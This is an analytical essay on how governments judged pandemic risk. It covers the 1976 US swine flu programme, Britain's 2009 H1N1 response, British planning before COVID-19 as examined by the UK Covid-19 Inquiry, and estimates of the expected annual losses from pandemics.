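In January 1976 respiratory illness spread through Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports that the camp held about 19,000 people. One soldier refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency in Atlanta, found swine flu in samples from him and three others.

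Flu specialists had reasons to worry. The virus resembled the one they blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 20 million people worldwide, including 500,000 in the United States. Hardly anyone under 50 would have had antibodies to it. Pandemics had followed the last two comparable changes in the flu virus, in 1957 and 1968, and many specialists expected another pandemic by the end of the decade.

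Investigators eventually confirmed 13 cases at the camp, including the man who died. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus, although *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by an official who ran a federal research institute at the time, puts the number at about 200. Either figure meant that the virus could pass from person to person. But searches in the rest of New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad found no human cases except those that investigators could trace to pigs. At Fort Dix, an ordinary flu strain called Victoria had displaced the swine virus. This was encouraging but inconclusive, because flu can fade in spring and return the next winter, and nobody had seen an outbreak like this one.

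### The odds that never reached the president

The CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. Most of them later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. They did not compare these estimates at the meeting because they regarded them as personal judgements, not science. Nobody there equated the virus with that of 1918, according to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*.

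Politicians heard something more alarming. David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote in a memo of "a strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. When David Mathews, Califano's predecessor, asked for the probability, an official replied, "Unknown." Mathews reasoned that an unknown probability had to be above zero, and that this was enough to require action. The same day, he wrote to the budget director that, on current projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". President Gerald Ford also heard that the probability was unknown. Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official, refused to give a number, though he once offered "one to 99".

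Neustadt and Fineberg point out that Mathews had merged two uncertainties, whether the virus would spread and how deadly it would be. If each had a 2% chance of going as badly as in 1918, the chance of both was 1 in 2,500, and the expected loss from a disaster that killed a million people was 400 deaths. If each had a 20% chance, the expected loss was 40,000 deaths. The possibility of a milder pandemic would add to both totals. In either case, Congress could reasonably have spent the $135 million that Ford requested, but 40,000 expected deaths would justify accepting far more disruption and side effects.

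Unlike the British risk scores and the median of five models, discussed earlier, which did not show how bad an outcome could be, Sencer's memo did not show how unlikely a bad outcome was. This poor information led policymakers to give the risk more weight than the advisers' own estimates supported.

### Two decisions rolled into one

Sencer told his superiors that the situation was "go or no go". Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs, and they had about two weeks to secure enough eggs to make the vaccine before winter. The memo recommended a programme to immunise 213 million people in three months. But the two-week deadline applied only to making the vaccine, so the decision to inject it could have waited until the summer or later.

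Russell Alexander, a public health professor and one of the CDC's advisers, wanted to make the vaccine, then wait for more evidence. At the March meeting he asked at what point the government would stop preparing to immunise everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. A *New York Times* reporter who attended recalled that nobody answered. Alexander was not among the experts who met Ford on 24 March. Ford asked them for objections, heard none, and announced that he would seek enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

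Sencer argued against waiting because the vaccine took two weeks to give protection, air travellers could spread the virus quickly, and his staff expected most vaccination programmes to need two to three months. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu researcher who had advised the government, still defended immediate vaccination decades later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the CDC's timetable was too pessimistic because the agency assumed that emergency clinics would close on Sundays and ignored the possibility of training reserve staff in advance. Sceptical state officials told them that their states could have planned and finished vaccination in two months if swine flu had reappeared, but by then nobody could test that claim.

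In June, Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine and stood beside Ford at the March announcement, called for stockpiling the vaccine. No swine flu had appeared even in the southern hemisphere, where the flu season was approaching its peak. Trials had shown that a single dose worked poorly in children, who had been the main spreaders of earlier pandemics. Most of the advisers still voted to go ahead with the programme.

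The right choice between vaccinating everyone in advance and stockpiling the vaccine depended on the probability of a pandemic, which nobody would state. Suppose that, in a pandemic, vaccinating everyone in advance would save 10,000 lives and using a stockpile after the next outbreak would save 5,000, a difference of 5,000 lives. Neustadt and Fineberg later estimated that the vaccine's worst side effect killed about one person in two million, which would mean 100 deaths if 200 million people were vaccinated.

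| Chance of a pandemic | Extra lives early vaccination would save, on average | Deaths from the side effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2% | 10 | 100 |

On these invented but not absurd figures, early vaccination is clearly right if the chance is at the top of the advisers' range, but no better than waiting if it is at the bottom. If a quiet summer had cut the chance to 0.2%, early vaccination would have been clearly wrong. Nobody knew in March how large the side effect would be, but Alexander was cautious anyway because he thought doctors should be conservative about putting anything foreign into 200 million bodies.

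Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known option value. Sencer's single decision gave up that benefit. Neustadt and Fineberg's main criticisms follow from this. They argued that officials decided more than they had to and did not prepare to reconsider. In 1977 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that such programmes include set points for formal review. Sencer answered that officials had in effect held three reviews, in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg replied that the first two hardly counted as reviews. Nobody had written down the assumptions behind the March decision, so officials could not check which had failed.

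### Forty million vaccinations

Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, and the programme stalled until Congress passed a law in August that moved most of the legal risk to the government. Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died soon after being vaccinated at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended their programmes. The CDC then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 normally die each day. Among a million people of that age, 100 or more would therefore die within a day of vaccination even if the vaccine were harmless. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the agency should have told the public this before the first injection.

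A real problem emerged in late November, when a doctor in Minnesota reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is occasionally fatal, after vaccination. Within about a week the state had three more cases, one of them fatal, and three cases in Alabama and one in New Jersey were then reported. The syndrome already affected an estimated 5,000 Americans a year, so a few cases among millions of vaccinated people did not prove that the vaccine was responsible. The CDC surveyed neurologists in 11 states, and the early results suggested that vaccinated people were at higher risk, but this did not convince all of the agency's advisers.

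By then more than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any previous flu season. At one death per two million, the syndrome would have killed about 20 of them. That toll was small compared with that of a serious pandemic, but since the spring the country had recorded only one human case of swine flu that investigators could not trace directly to pigs. Officials could not ask people to consent to a risk that nobody could yet quantify, so they suspended the programme on 16 December, and mass vaccination never resumed.

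The decision in March to make the vaccine was sound given the evidence available, but the commitment to inject it regardless of what happened next was not, as Alexander said at the time.

### Britain's worst case in 2009

Laboratories confirmed cases of a new H1N1 flu virus in Mexico and the United States on 23 April 2009, and Britain found its first two cases on 27 April. On 29 April the prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced plans for the national stockpile of antiviral drugs, according to the timeline in the official review by Hine (2010), *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*.

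The early projections relied on poor Mexican data about both deaths and infections. A fatality ratio is the number of deaths divided by the number of people infected, but early in an outbreak doctors mostly count people ill enough to seek help. If 100 people have died and hospitals know of 2,000 cases, the virus appears to kill 5%. If another 198,000 people caught it and stayed at home, the true figure is 0.05%. Only blood surveys can find those people. Straight Statistics' *Flu deaths* notes that Britain had no survey results until September, after the first wave, and that nobody could sensibly estimate the ratio without them.

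In July 2009 England's chief medical officer, Sir Liam Donaldson, said that the outbreak could kill as many as 65,000 people in a reasonable worst case. Hine recorded that the government's general plan for a flu pandemic had a worst case of 750,000 extra deaths. By March 2010 the known toll was 457, less than 1% of Donaldson's figure.

A worst case should exceed the actual outcome nearly every time, so that gap does not show that Donaldson was wrong. But a worst-case figure does not show how likely that case is, which ministers need to know to judge whether a response is worth the money. The British response cost £1.2 billion, according to Williams (2010). Suppose that it would have halved a toll of 65,000. If that toll had a 10% chance of occurring, the government was paying about £370,000 for each life it could expect to save. If the chance was 1%, it was paying about £3.7 million.

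About £655 million of the total went on preparations, including antiviral drugs, face masks and deals with vaccine suppliers. Officials planned to buy 132 million doses of vaccine. The Independent's *Swine flu plan cost £1.2bn but report praises response* reported that the contract with one supplier, GlaxoSmithKline, had no break clause, so the government still had to pay after it learned that the virus was mild. In agreeing to this contract, the government repeated the mistake of 1976. However, a manufacturer with many anxious customers could have charged more for a break clause or supplied Britain later.

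Hine judged the response "proportionate and effective". StrategicRISK's *An official inquiry finds that the UK was well prepared* reported that she also found the preparations good value, because vaccination is cheap compared with the value of the lives it saves. This seems right for the first orders, since officials had to place them before anyone could estimate how deadly the virus was. Hine declined to say what the worst-case figure for planning should be, and recommended that the chief scientific adviser convene a group to review how planners calculated their scenarios.

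### The accusations against the World Health Organization

Critics accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of rushing to declare a pandemic, the sixth and highest phase on its scale, to benefit vaccine manufacturers. The WHO had kept the membership of its advisory committee secret, which made the charge hard to rebut. Its terminology was also a problem, because a correct declaration could still lead the public to expect mass death. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* explains that the term "pandemic" refers to how far a new flu virus has spread, whatever its severity.

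The WHO commissioned a review committee under Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the study of the 1976 programme. The committee found no evidence that companies had influenced the decision or tried to, but concluded that the WHO had failed to manage possible conflicts of interest among its experts (Zarocostas, 2011, *WHO processes on dealing with a pandemic need to be overhauled*). It also called the definition of a pandemic "needlessly complex" (Cheng, 2011, *WHO's response to swine flu pandemic flawed*). According to a summary by ECDC, the European Union's disease agency, the committee did not think the WHO had exaggerated the pandemic's severity.

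These findings deserve some weight, although the WHO chose who would investigate it. The committee stressed that no critic had produced direct evidence of commercial influence, but that does not show there was none, and weak rules on conflicts of interest would make such influence harder to detect.

### Why false alarms are easy to see

Reuel Stallones, another of the CDC's advisers in 1976, explained his vote with a grid of four outcomes, in which the government either ran a programme or didn't, and a pandemic either came or didn't. Only a pandemic without a programme would cause avoidable harm, so he favoured a programme. Neustadt and Fineberg called this simplistic because it ignores side effects, money and trust. A similar grid is more useful for working out what the public sees.

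| | Severe outcome | Mild outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Government acts | People see the deaths that still occur, but not the ones it prevented | People see the cost and the side effects, and critics call the programme a waste |
| Government does not act | People see the disaster and ask who ignored the warning | Nobody notices that the government took a gamble |

Successful prevention is hard to recognise because nobody observes what would have happened without it. A false alarm leaves visible evidence, such as bills, unused vaccine and sometimes injured patients. One of President Ford's advisers told him that he could not win politically, because voters would have sore arms in October if no pandemic came, and nothing he had done would seem enough if one did.

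Fear of blame was part of the reason Ford went ahead anyway. A colleague warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Mathews thought no politician could tell voters afterwards that the chance had seemed too low to act on. Officials who fear failing to act on a real threat (the bottom-left cell of the grid) will overreact, and those who fear acting on a false alarm (the top-right cell) will hold back. In 1976 the memory of the 1918 pandemic made the first fear much stronger, but a recent false alarm might make the second one stronger.

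### Did the false alarms slow later officials?

Neustadt and Fineberg expected that, after 1976, people would accuse the CDC of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new. A television science reporter told them that the agency had lost its innocence. More than a year later, the officials most involved still flushed when they talked about the programme. Califano ruled out keeping Cooper, largely because of what it had come to symbolise. This is good evidence that a false alarm can damage careers and reputations, but it does not show that anyone later responded too slowly.

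The programme's effect on later flu policy is ambiguous. Within weeks of the suspension, Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home, and Califano released a combined vaccine for high-risk patients even though it contained the swine flu component. A year later, as Russian flu spread, he backed federal money to help states vaccinate the 42 million people at high risk. Some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at a plan "from the same folks who brought us swine flu", and Congress had not approved it when Neustadt and Fineberg finished writing. But a House subcommittee was also holding out for an overdue report on legal liability, and Russian flu matched a mild virus from the 1950s, so a smaller programme may have been appropriate.

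There is little sign that the 1976 programme made governments reluctant to act in the long term. Before 1976, American planning mostly began after a new virus had appeared. By 2009, three-quarters of the world's countries had pandemic plans, according to ECDC. Within about two months of its first cases that year, Britain committed itself to obtaining vaccine for its whole population. But other scares, such as bird flu, may explain much of this preparation, and Britain had not experienced the American fiasco itself.

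There is even less evidence of later delay after 2009. Hine's warning that a mild pandemic should not "lead to complacency", reported by UPI (2010), does not show that it did. The experiments described earlier, in which people took a known gamble more often after several rounds without a loss, suggest one way that complacency could develop, but they did not test the effect of being blamed for a false alarm. A proper test would compare how officials who had been through a false alarm and officials who had not responded to the same new warning. Without that comparison, the claim that these two episodes made governments slower to respond is plausible but weakly supported.

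## British pandemic planning before COVID-19

From 2005 until COVID-19 arrived, British officials ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency the country faced. Their worst case was 750,000 deaths, later raised to 820,000, far more than COVID-19 caused in Britain. The country was still badly prepared, but not simply because officials underestimated how large a disaster could be.

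The fullest account of the planning is *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The Inquiry can compel people to give evidence, and for this report it called 68 witnesses and gathered more than 18,000 relevant documents. The witnesses spoke with hindsight, as in the Harvard study of the 1976 programme.

### One scenario for each kind of disease

Until 2019 the Cabinet Office produced two classified risk assessments. One covered emergencies within Britain, including epidemics, over the next five years, and the other covered wider threats to national security over the next 20 years. That year officials merged them into the National Security Risk Assessment. The House of Lords committee later criticised its two-year outlook and averaged impact scores.

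In 2014 and 2016, officials left out any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. In 2019, the threshold was 1 in 100,000 over the next one to two years. A coronavirus pandemic would almost certainly have met both thresholds, because two dangerous new coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had appeared since 2002. The risk dropped out at the next step, when officials grouped similar risks and wrote one reasonable worst-case scenario to represent each group.

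For infectious diseases in humans they wrote two. In the table, casualties are people who are harmed but survive.

| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: casualties | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

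Planners assumed that half the population would fall ill in an influenza pandemic and that 2.5% of those people would die. In a population of 65.6 million, that gives 820,000 deaths.

Officials also had little evidence of how likely a pandemic was. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his officials told him that the chance of a pandemic in any year was 3%, because there had been three in the twentieth century. Three pandemics in 100 years are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with an annual chance from about 0.6% to 8.8%.

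The same briefing gave the reasonable worst case of 750,000 deaths. The 3% was the annual chance of any pandemic, while the 750,000 was the toll of a very bad one, so a minister who read the two figures together could easily have given influenza too much weight. Multiplying them gives 22,500 expected deaths a year, but if only one pandemic in ten were that bad, the worst case would contribute 2,250.

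Officials treated emerging diseases very differently. In 2013 an expert committee told the health department that an outbreak of a new infectious disease was likely, but that nobody could yet estimate its likelihood or impact more precisely. The department based its scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which had caused one confirmed infection in Britain and no deaths. The risk assessment still gave an estimate of about 200 deaths. Hallett calls the reliance on SARS alone a significant error. It is also the clearest case in the British record of poor information leading officials to underestimate an extreme risk.

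### Planning to cope with deaths

The two scenarios rested on opposite assumptions about how the government would respond. Officials calculated the influenza toll of 820,000 without any countermeasures, because they could not predict how well these would work. The 2019 assessment's figure of 200 for an emerging disease assumed that basic contact tracing (finding the people whom a patient may have infected) would control the outbreak. A planner who saw only the totals might conclude that tracing was useful only for small outbreaks, even though the scenario assumed that tracing had kept the outbreak small.

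The government based its influenza plans on its scenario for an influenza pandemic. In 2011 the health department published the only nationwide pandemic strategy. The department thought that containing a new influenza virus, either abroad or on arrival, would almost certainly be impossible, and that local measures could not be relied on to buy time. It wanted local services to be able to cope with between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. Perhaps half of these would come in the worst three weeks, or 5,000 to 7,500 a day.

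Hallett distinguishes two ways of fighting an epidemic without a vaccine. Mitigation slows the spread so that hospitals can manage, although about as many people may eventually catch the disease. Suppression cuts the spread so sharply that infections fall. The 2011 strategy described the effect of mitigation as "not certain" and did not mention suppression. Under it, the government would encourage healthy people to carry on with their normal lives and rely on them to follow its advice voluntarily.

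Plans for emerging diseases were also closely matched to a scenario of 200 deaths. England's health service set up four two-bed centres to treat dangerous airborne diseases. Public Health England, the agency responsible for contact tracing, used "large scale" to describe an outbreak of a few hundred cases. For more than a decade, the risk assessments stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for this plan, never received it, and is not satisfied that it ever existed.

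Hancock told the Inquiry that planning to cope with a pandemic instead of stopping it was a much bigger mistake than preparing for the wrong virus. He had run the department for about 18 months before COVID-19 arrived, so he had reason to blame a doctrine he had inherited. Sir Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only "half" agreed. He accepted that officials had not thought enough about how to stop a pandemic, but thought it sensible to have a practical plan for when everything else fails. That is a good reason to have such a plan, but not to rely on it alone.

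### A different kind of extreme

Planners can estimate the total danger accurately and still make the wrong preparations. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year of a pandemic that would kill 400,000 people if nobody stopped it, which gives an expected loss of 12,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that a large testing and tracing system would save 100,000 lives in one out of three such pandemics and none in the other two. The system would then save an average of 1,000 lives a year. A planner who assumes that every pandemic will be the kind in which the system saves nobody still gets an expected loss of 12,000 deaths a year, but concludes that the system is worthless.

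British planners made roughly this mistake. They allowed for an influenza pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands of people and for a new disease that tracing could contain, but not for a new disease that was as deadly as the influenza and could also be contained by tracing. If officials had doubled the death toll in the influenza scenario to 1.6 million, they would have had reason to plan for more hospital beds and mortuary space, but no additional reason to buy tests.

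The British case complicates the claim that policymakers underweight extreme risks. British planners gave the danger plenty of weight, and perhaps too much, relative to the expected loss from all pandemics. But they gave far too little weight to pandemics that the government could have slowed, which mattered for judging what each possible precaution was worth. Nordhaus argued that a catastrophe should affect the choice of policy only if some policy can change it. The British case shows that applying this rule depends heavily on whether planners have asked what a policy could change.

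Nobody had also assessed how extreme the economic cost of the response could be. In April 2022 a cross-government board noted that lockdown had contributed to the economy shrinking by 25% between February and April 2020, and called lockdown's absence from the risk assessments a significant gap. George Osborne, who ran the Treasury from 2010 to 2016, told the Inquiry that nobody had thought a lockdown possible until China imposed one. Catherine Little, a senior Treasury official, said the department lacked the resources to write detailed plans for every contingency. Hallett accepts that a rigid plan would have been little use, but thinks the Treasury could have worked out its main options for a range of pandemics.

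### Could planners have foreseen it?

Several government bodies described COVID-19 to the Inquiry as a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have predicted it. Hallett rejects this description because outbreaks of SARS and MERS had come before it. In 2017 and 2018, the World Health Organization had also listed both diseases as urgent research priorities, and in 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an illness that nobody had yet identified.

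The list does not show that anyone thought a coronavirus pandemic more likely than an influenza one, because it covered gaps in research and left out influenza on the grounds that vaccines for it already existed. Experts across the Western world were advising governments that influenza was the greater danger, and Hallett agrees that it was and still is. But planners only had to consider that a pandemic might not be influenza, without predicting which virus would cause it, and SARS had given them good reason to do that.

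Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the assessments, objected that her staff lacked the capacity to write several scenarios for pandemics. This objection is much weaker for pandemics, which officials themselves ranked as the top risk, than it would be for writing five scenarios for each of the 130 or so risks on the list, where it would be strong.

In October 2013 Sir Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to warn the prime minister, David Cameron, that officials used the risk assessment fairly well to plan for handling emergencies and clearing up afterwards, but less consistently to decide how to prevent them. He made the same point to Cabinet Office officials twice in 2014, and told the Inquiry that he had begun "to sound like a broken record".

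### What the exercises found

British officials rehearsed for a coronavirus outbreak as early as 2003. Exercise Shipshape, held that June after Britain's first SARS case, drew attention to contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and care homes. That December, participants in Northern Ireland's Exercise Goliath asked for more discussion of how to stop the first cases from spreading. A 2005 Health Protection Agency report found that other countries had controlled SARS by tracing and isolating people, without a rapid test, a vaccine or an effective treatment.

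Exercise Alice, held in February 2016, was the planning exercise that most resembled the COVID-19 pandemic. Its scenario began with three MERS patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its 2015 MERS outbreak. They agreed 12 actions, including a plan to expand MERS testing, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation.

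The health department never assigned these actions to anyone. Its most senior civil servant, Sir Christopher Wormald, told the Inquiry that officials had pursued some of them in part. They did not finish the paper on South Korea or the work on quarantine. In September 2020 the department acknowledged that it might have started building testing systems earlier if it had better understood how Asian countries had responded. A briefing paper costs very little, so a shortage of money cannot fully explain why officials did not finish this one.

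In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic that would cause 200,000 to 400,000 deaths. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals and social care had too little spare capacity, and participants relied on their memories of the mild 2009 pandemic instead of reading the plans.

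The organisers set Exercise Cygnus in the seventh week of a simulated pandemic, so nobody practised stopping the virus when it first arrived. Participants in Exercise Alice had practised tracing contacts, but for only 50 cases. Each exercise tested the country against one of the two official scenarios, so neither could show how it would handle an outbreak that fell between the two.

Ministers came close to finding the gap. At a meeting in February 2017, a committee that included the prime minister, Theresa May, agreed that the government should:

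- consider whether asking people outside essential services to stay at home would slow the virus;
- plan for pandemics with different characteristics;
- look at more radical ways to control transmission.

Officials then set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, whose work plan left out all three. The plan covered the rationing of hospital treatment, social care, excess deaths, staff absence and a draft law. These were reasonable priorities for influenza. In August 2017 Hammond warned that the health department had not committed enough resources even to this programme. The ministerial committee never met again, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018.

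Participants in the exercises had identified the right measures, and ministers had asked officials to study some of them. But the request never made it into the officials' work plan, and the committee that might have noticed had stopped meeting. Poor information does not explain this failure, since better estimates of the risk would probably not have prevented it.

After its MERS outbreak, South Korea built isolation facilities and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Taiwan used its experience of SARS in a similar way, and both countries identified and isolated early COVID-19 cases rapidly. British officials had read about the same outbreaks, but their country had barely suffered from them. This fits the laboratory finding that people choose differently when they learn about risks from experience rather than from descriptions, although the comparison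 involves only two countries, which differ from Britain in many other ways.

### Early 2020

Doctors in the Chinese city of Wuhan detected a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in late December 2019. The British government ordered people to stay at home on 23 March 2020. *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report* (Hallett, 2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, examines how the governments of the United Kingdom, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland made their decisions. In the Inquiry's *November newsletter* (2025), Hallett summed up their response as "too little, too late" and blamed a lack of information and urgency at the start.

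According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, Hallett found that all four governments failed to appreciate the scale of the threat. "Misleading assurances" from the health department made this worse, as did the common belief that Britain was well prepared. That belief had some basis, because the country had a pandemic plan and international assessments of its preparedness had been favourable. But as Hallett noted in her first report, Britain was prepared only to carry out the 2011 strategy, a plan for managing deaths.

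Some information was missing because of earlier decisions. In January 2017, Public Health England acknowledged that laboratories might run short of capacity in an outbreak, which would limit both diagnosis and data. Its chief executive told the Inquiry that the agency took no steps before COVID-19 to make a rapid expansion of capacity possible. A government that cannot test many people cannot tell how far a virus has spread, and may mistake a lack of confirmed cases for a lack of infections.

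Waiting for better data can be sensible. In 1976 it would have done little harm, because swine flu had stopped spreading. Waiting is much more harmful when cases are multiplying. If each case has about 13 contacts, as assumed in Exercise Alice, and cases double every four days, 50 cases become 5,000 in just under four weeks, and the number of contacts to trace rises from 650 to 65,000. A tracing service with ten times the capacity would be overwhelmed only about 13 days later, unless its work also slowed the spread. Greater capacity would have helped Britain most if the government had used it early, so investment before 2020 could not have made up for a lack of urgency.

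Hallett says that by the time ministers first considered a compulsory lockdown, it was already too late to avoid one. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) gives her view that the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021 undoubtedly saved lives, but became inevitable only because of what the four governments had done and failed to do. The second claim is hard to prove because it depends on whether earlier, milder measures would have been enough in Britain, and the experience of South Korea and Taiwan suggests only that they might have been.

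Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, also criticised the lockdown, telling the Inquiry that officials had improvised it during the emergency, with no guidelines on when to begin and no clear idea of what it should achieve. Hancock defended the decision to abandon the 2011 strategy, which he called "woefully inadequate". They could both be right, since the strategy offered no way to stop the virus and nobody had examined the harms and benefits of its replacement in advance.

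Hallett also makes allowances for the people who took these decisions, saying that they worked under extreme pressure and that "there was often no right answer or good outcome" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry). The lack of urgency is a more serious criticism than any particular wrong forecast if officials are judged by whether they made sensible use of what they knew or could easily have found out. The prime minister, Starmer (2025), told Parliament on the day of publication that Hallett had also found that governments failed to learn lessons and repeated their mistakes.

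### What has changed since

Officials began to revise the risk assessment before the Inquiry reported. In September 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering, which the Cabinet Office had asked to review the assessment, recommended using several scenarios for each risk. The 2022 assessment included broader scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases, and the government published an updated public register in August 2023. In July 2021, a board for all types of pandemic had replaced the influenza board. The health department also said it would concentrate on capabilities useful against many diseases instead of on plans for one.

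In July 2024, Hallett welcomed the new scenarios but described the work as unfinished. The 2022 assessment did not appear to cover how one emergency might set off another. She recommended that the four governments stop relying on single worst-case scenarios, assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, and consider how to prevent emergencies as well as deal with their consequences.

She also wanted planners to give less weight to likelihood, as the engineers had advised. This is reasonable when probabilities are little more than guesses, but planners cannot ignore likelihood altogether. To publish the costs and benefits of accepting each major risk compared with reducing it, as she also recommended, governments need some estimate of how likely the risk is. Without even rough probabilities, officials could also prepare for whichever scenario suited their budget. Planners would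 do better to give each scenario a range of probabilities and state clearly what response it assumes.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* lists responses from all four governments to the first report. It still listed no response to the second after the Inquiry published its third report, on healthcare, in March 2026. The last fixed deadline in the first report, for reducing the number of committees that deal with emergencies, passed in July 2026. The full risk assessment has been classified throughout, so outsiders cannot easily check whether officials now plan for several kinds of pandemic or have only reworded the old scenarios.

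Hallett also called for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, running from the first outbreak through several waves. She recommended that the government responsible for any emergency exercise publish a plan within six months, listing each step it will take and the body that will carry it out. Under that rule, the health department would have had to name the body writing the paper on South Korea by August 2016.

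## Spending on pandemic preparedness against expected losses

British planners expected a severe pandemic but prepared few ways of stopping one. Critics accuse other governments of a similar failing, spending far too little on a known danger. Testing this accusation requires estimating what pandemics cost in an average year and roughly how much of that cost preparedness spending could prevent.

Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018) say in *Pandemic risk* that their estimate of the expected annual loss from influenza pandemics is the first to include the value of lives lost. They define a severe pandemic as one that kills at least one person in 1,000, or about 7.4 million people based on the 2015 world population.

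| | Moderate pandemic | Severe pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in any year | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Average deaths if it happens | 1.8 million | 43 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 37,000 | 680,000 |

Severe pandemics are slightly rarer than moderate ones but account for about 95% of the expected deaths. A government in office for four years has only about a 6% chance of facing a severe one.

To put a dollar value on deaths, Fan and colleagues drew on studies of how people trade income against small risks of dying. They assumed that a person in a rich country would give up 1.6% of average annual income, about $660, to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. If 10,000 people each do so, they spend $6.6 million and avoid one death on average. In the poorest countries, the assumed share was 0.7% of a much smaller income, which values a death at about $55,000. They also gave more weight to the deaths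 of younger people.

The expected loss from 720,000 deaths a year was $490 billion, or 0.6% of world income. Rich countries would suffer about 4% of the deaths but 37% of the loss. Someone who thinks a life should count equally everywhere could instead value every death at $1.3 million, a worldwide figure used in later work, which would raise the loss to about $940 billion.

Lost income adds another $80 billion, bringing the total to $570 billion. But in a 2017 article with the same title, Fan and colleagues estimated the total loss at about $500 billion.

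### Why a later estimate looks higher

In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) put the expected loss from pandemics of every kind at $712 billion a year. They describe their estimates as lower than those of Fan and colleagues, yet this figure looks higher. The reason seems to be that it is an average over an endless future in which losses grow by 1.6% a year as incomes rise. With future losses discounted at 4%, the average is 4 ÷ (4 − 1.6), or 1.67, times the first-year loss, which is about $427 billion.

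The first-year figure is lower mainly because Glennerster and colleagues expect fewer deaths. Deaths account for about $311 billion of it. At $1.3 million per death, that implies roughly 240,000 deaths a year, a third of the earlier number. Their formula gives about a 0.4% annual chance of an epidemic that kills people at a rate of at least one in 1,000 a year. Fan and colleagues put the chance of a roughly similar event at 1.6%. Glennerster and colleagues think earlier work relied too much on distant history and so gave too little weight to progress against disease.

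A higher average value for each death partly offsets this difference. The later study also adds the cost of school closures. It assumes that pupils lose $10 of future earnings for every $13.80 of lost output, the ratio for COVID-19. The estimate of lost output comes from only five outbreaks (the 1918 flu, SARS, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19).

The table shows how the loss changes with the assumptions, in billions of dollars. The last column follows from the formula above.

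| Assumption changed | Average annual loss | Loss in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 712 | 427 |
| Pandemics half as likely | 356 | 214 |
| Cap on deaths halved | 494 | 296 |
| No cap short of human extinction | 1,486 | 892 |
| Future losses discounted at 2% | 2,136 | 427 |

The cap matters here for the same reason as in the climate models. Glennerster and colleagues set it at 17.8 deaths per 1,000 people a year, or about 140 million deaths a year today, based on the highest credible toll for the 1918 flu. Removing the cap doubles the expected loss, but the increase comes entirely from epidemics deadlier than any in the data, which go back to 1600.

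The discount rate changes the headline figure even more, but it doesn't change the loss expected next year. A minister who hears that pandemics cost "$2 trillion a year" should therefore ask whether that is the expected loss for this year or an average that includes losses to much richer future generations.

### One severe pandemic in three centuries

Fan and colleagues identified seven influenza pandemics since 1700 with a substantial known death toll. Six of them killed between 3 and 8 people in every 10,000, so the researchers assumed two moderate pandemics a century. Only the 1918 pandemic, which killed between 110 and 270 people in every 10,000, was severe by their definition.

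One event is not enough to estimate a probability, let alone how quickly the probability falls as pandemics get worse. Fan and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to results from a commercial model built for insurers. They also tried an exponential curve, which has a thinner tail. The table gives the average number of years between pandemics at least as deadly as each one listed.

| Deaths worldwide | Fat-tailed curve | Exponential curve | Insurers' model |
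|---|---|---|---|
| Over 7 million | 63 | 10 | – |
| 21–33 million, a repeat of 1918 | 175 | 150 | 100–200 |
| About 100 million | 875 | 27 million | 1,000 |

The two curves give nearly the same estimate for a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. For a pandemic three to five times as deadly, their estimates differ by a factor of about 30,000. The fat-tailed curve fits better, but the researchers judged the fit only against another model, whose full results they could not see.

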